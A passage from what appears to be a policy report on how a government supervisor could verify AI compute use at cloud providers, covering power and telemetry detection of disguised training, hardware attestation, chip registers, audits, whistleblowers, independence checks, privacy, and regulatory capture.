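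Researchers have recently tested how reliably such signals reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses an outside probe attached to a chip's power supply, so its measurements do not depend on software the operator controls. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe to look for departures from recordings of permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole building.

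| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% for the hardest cases | up to 8 chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest disguise; at least 98% with a second test | one chip |
| Kimpson | detected at least 99.9% of the time | at least 99.9% for five disguises | one chip and a small model |
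| Kimpson and colleagues | at least 96% of runs, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs within a day for the best disguise | simulated data |

These results are encouraging, but none comes from a working cluster with tens of thousands of chips. The building meter also detects a regular cycle, so other repetitive work could be mistaken for training. Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for ordinary users.

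Disguising a chip's work wastes much of its computing power, which helps the supervisor. Gargiulo and Kulp found that four methods of hiding reduced the chip's output by between 28% and 69%. In small-scale training, the method that best hid the work from the building meter required 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, Northfield would have to spend another $241 million, which might deter a company but not necessarily a government.

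Even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent customers if few rentals conceal training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary work. If a supervisor checked 1,000 large rentals and ten of them concealed training, a test with that false-alarm rate that caught nearly all ten would also produce about 30 false alarms, so about three out of four flagged customers would be innocent. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but not to cut it off.

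Kimpson's method also depends on who makes the recordings of permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to make the recordings themselves and control what the chips run during them.

#### Questions that need code or data

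A provider would have to read Northfield's files to learn which data Northfield used, how it designed its model or whether it ran a required safety test. Cloud contracts generally forbid this, and few developers would rent from a competitor that read their files.

Hardware attestation might let a customer prove such facts without handing over its files. A protected area of the chip runs an agreed program, and the chip signs the result with a secret key that the chipmaker built in. The supervisor checks the signature to confirm, for example, that the safety test ran on this model, without seeing the model itself. H100s have such protected areas. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that the techniques still needed testing in real data centres. Monfared and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current chips provide few readings an outsider can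 trust and that well-funded adversaries can modify them.

### Evidence from outside the provider

Tax authorities have long checked one party's report against another's. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that between 2014 and 2016, Americans misreported about 1% of income when employers reported it and withheld the tax, but 55% when hardly anyone else reported it. A supervisor could likewise require Northfield to declare its chips and their use separately, then compare the declaration with the provider's. This works less well if the two have agreed to report the same false information. The supervisor would then need records from companies with less to gain from the deception, such as the electricity supplier, the owner of the building or the bank that lent against the chips.

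#### A register of chips

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The chipmaker would enter each sale and the owner would enter each move. If the register showed 80,000 chips at a site where the provider had reported 60,000, the supervisor would know to ask about the other 20,000. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a register is not enough, because it does not record what the chips are doing.

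Inspectors could test the register by checking a random sample of chips. If 1,000 of a provider's 60,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 200 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 97% of the time. A sample of the same size would work about as well for a fleet ten times as large if the same proportion were missing. Inspectors would have to choose the serial numbers themselves and arrive with little warning, or the provider could move chips between sites to fill the gaps.

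#### Inspectors and auditors

During a visit, inspectors could also check the reported figures against the original machine logs and install a power meter that the provider cannot adjust. Visits cost more than reading reports, so it would make sense to visit mainly the largest clusters, plus a few others chosen at random.

Outside auditors could do more of the routine work, but someone has to check the auditors. In 2023, inspectors from the American audit regulator found that 46% of the company audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors select many audits that look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The Gujarat experiment strongly supports letting the supervisor assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

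#### Whistleblowers

An engineer who has seen the logs may know more than any auditor. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered.

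A compute law would need to protect whistleblowers at providers as well as developers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not cover an engineer at a specialist cloud who noticed a false usage report. A compute law should also let employees go directly to the supervisor and hand over relevant logs, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. A reward would help because employees who come forward could lose high pay, but it might attract weak accusations that the supervisor would need staff to sort through.

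### When the provider is also the developer

Google rents chips to outsiders and also supplies its own laboratory, so the supervisor would need two sets of checks. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant trying to deceive the provider from an operator trying to deceive a regulator. A tenant controls only its own software, while an operator controls the machines and can alter their readings unless the hardware prevents it.

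| Check | Separate companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | useful | no use for in-house teams |
| Matching reports | useful unless they collude | little use, since one company writes both |
| Readings from the chips | useful if the provider is honest | weak, since the company controls the software |
| Supervisor's power meter | useful | useful |
| Chip register | useful | useful, if factories report chips the company designs itself |
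| Inspections and assigned auditors | useful | essential |
| Whistleblowers | staff of either company | staff of the one company |
| Hardware attestation | promising | weak if the company designs the chips and holds the keys |

The last row of the table applies especially to Google, which designs its TPUs and the software that controls them. An Nvidia chip in Meta's data centre, by contrast, could sign its statements with a key that Meta does not hold. For TPUs, an outside laboratory would have to examine the design, or the supervisor would have to rely on its own meters and visits.

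### Checking independence and fair treatment

The supervisor would also have to verify the last part of the report, that Northfield paid the standard price, and determine whether the provider was independent enough to judge Northfield. To measure the financial tie, auditors would need every share certificate, loan, guarantee and side agreement between the two companies. They could compare these with Northfield's records, which should show the same debts. They would also have to trace payments through subsidiaries and separate data-centre companies, and check what the provider had counted as AI revenue.

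A supervisor could test whether a provider's stake in a developer affected anyone's judgement, which documents cannot show. It could take 20 suspicious cases involving developers the provider partly owned and 20 similar cases involving other customers, remove the names, and have an outside examiner decide them again. If the provider had dismissed 18 of the first group and only ten of the second, while the examiner saw no difference between the groups, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The supervisor could also arrange for a cooperative developer to run an undeclared training job and see whether the provider noticed and reported it. Repeating this test would give a rough estimate of how often concealment succeeds.

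To check whether a provider treats customers fairly, auditors would compare its record of chip requests with the logs of which machines each customer used. The provider could rewrite the request record later, so it should send the supervisor a copy every day.

American housing officials look for discrimination by sending out pairs of applicants who are alike except for a trait such as race. A compute supervisor could similarly place two orders for 64 chips, one from a company that competes with the provider and one from a company that doesn't. This would not work for an order of 30,000 chips, because the provider would recognise every genuine buyer of that size. For those contracts, auditors would have to compare prices, delivery dates and the length of each commitment.

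### Privacy and trade secrets

A supervisor that collected all of this would know when every leading developer planned to train its next model. Competitors and foreign governments would badly want that information, and a regulator's systems can be breached. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million.

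Heim and colleagues would limit the damage by keeping detailed records with the provider unless the government needed them for an investigation. The supervisor would routinely receive only totals, such as the number of chips and operations. It could also store developers' names separately from their usage figures, and destroy records once they were too old to be useful. These are good precautions, but they make investigations harder. A supervisor with only monthly totals could add up a training run split among three providers, but it would need more detailed data to prove that the three parts belonged together.

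Physical measurements can also reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less, so a supervisor could start there and attach probes to individual chips only when something looks wrong. The supervisor could also keep the detailed readings on a sealed computer at the site and take away only the result.

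American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without permission. A similar rule would have to cover outside auditors, who might otherwise go to work for a competitor and use what they had learned.

### Who would do the checking

Few people understand both large AI clusters and auditing, and supervised companies can pay them far more than a government can. BIS reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025. One of Egan and Heim's four recommendations was to build government expertise, and they wanted officials to design the scheme with industry. Working with industry would probably make the rules more practical, but it would also give providers an early chance to weaken them.

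Funding should not be an obstacle. A supervisor with 300 staff would need a budget of $100 million a year, about 0.013% of the $770 billion that the largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. A levy on providers could pay for it, as long as the law set the amount and no company could threaten to withhold its share.

Capture is harder to prevent. A supervisor with only a handful of companies to watch would meet the same executives every month, depend on their engineers for explanations, and lose staff to their companies. It might come to see a provider's difficulties as its own. Political pressure could be a bigger problem if ministers regarded the provider as a national champion.

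American bank supervision provides unusually good evidence on what makes supervisors lenient, because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the difference partly to state officials' concern for the local economy and to their smaller resources. They found no sign that officials were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, which suggests that banning supervisors from taking jobs at the firms they supervise would not be enough to prevent leniency.

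A compute supervisor could use the same arrangement deliberately. Two teams, perhaps from different agencies or allied countries, could take turns examining each provider, and the supervisor could publish how often each team found a fault. A large gap would suggest that one team had become too lenient or the other too strict. Sharing the work with an ally would also make it harder for one government to protect its favourite company, though each government would have to trust the other with its developers' secrets.
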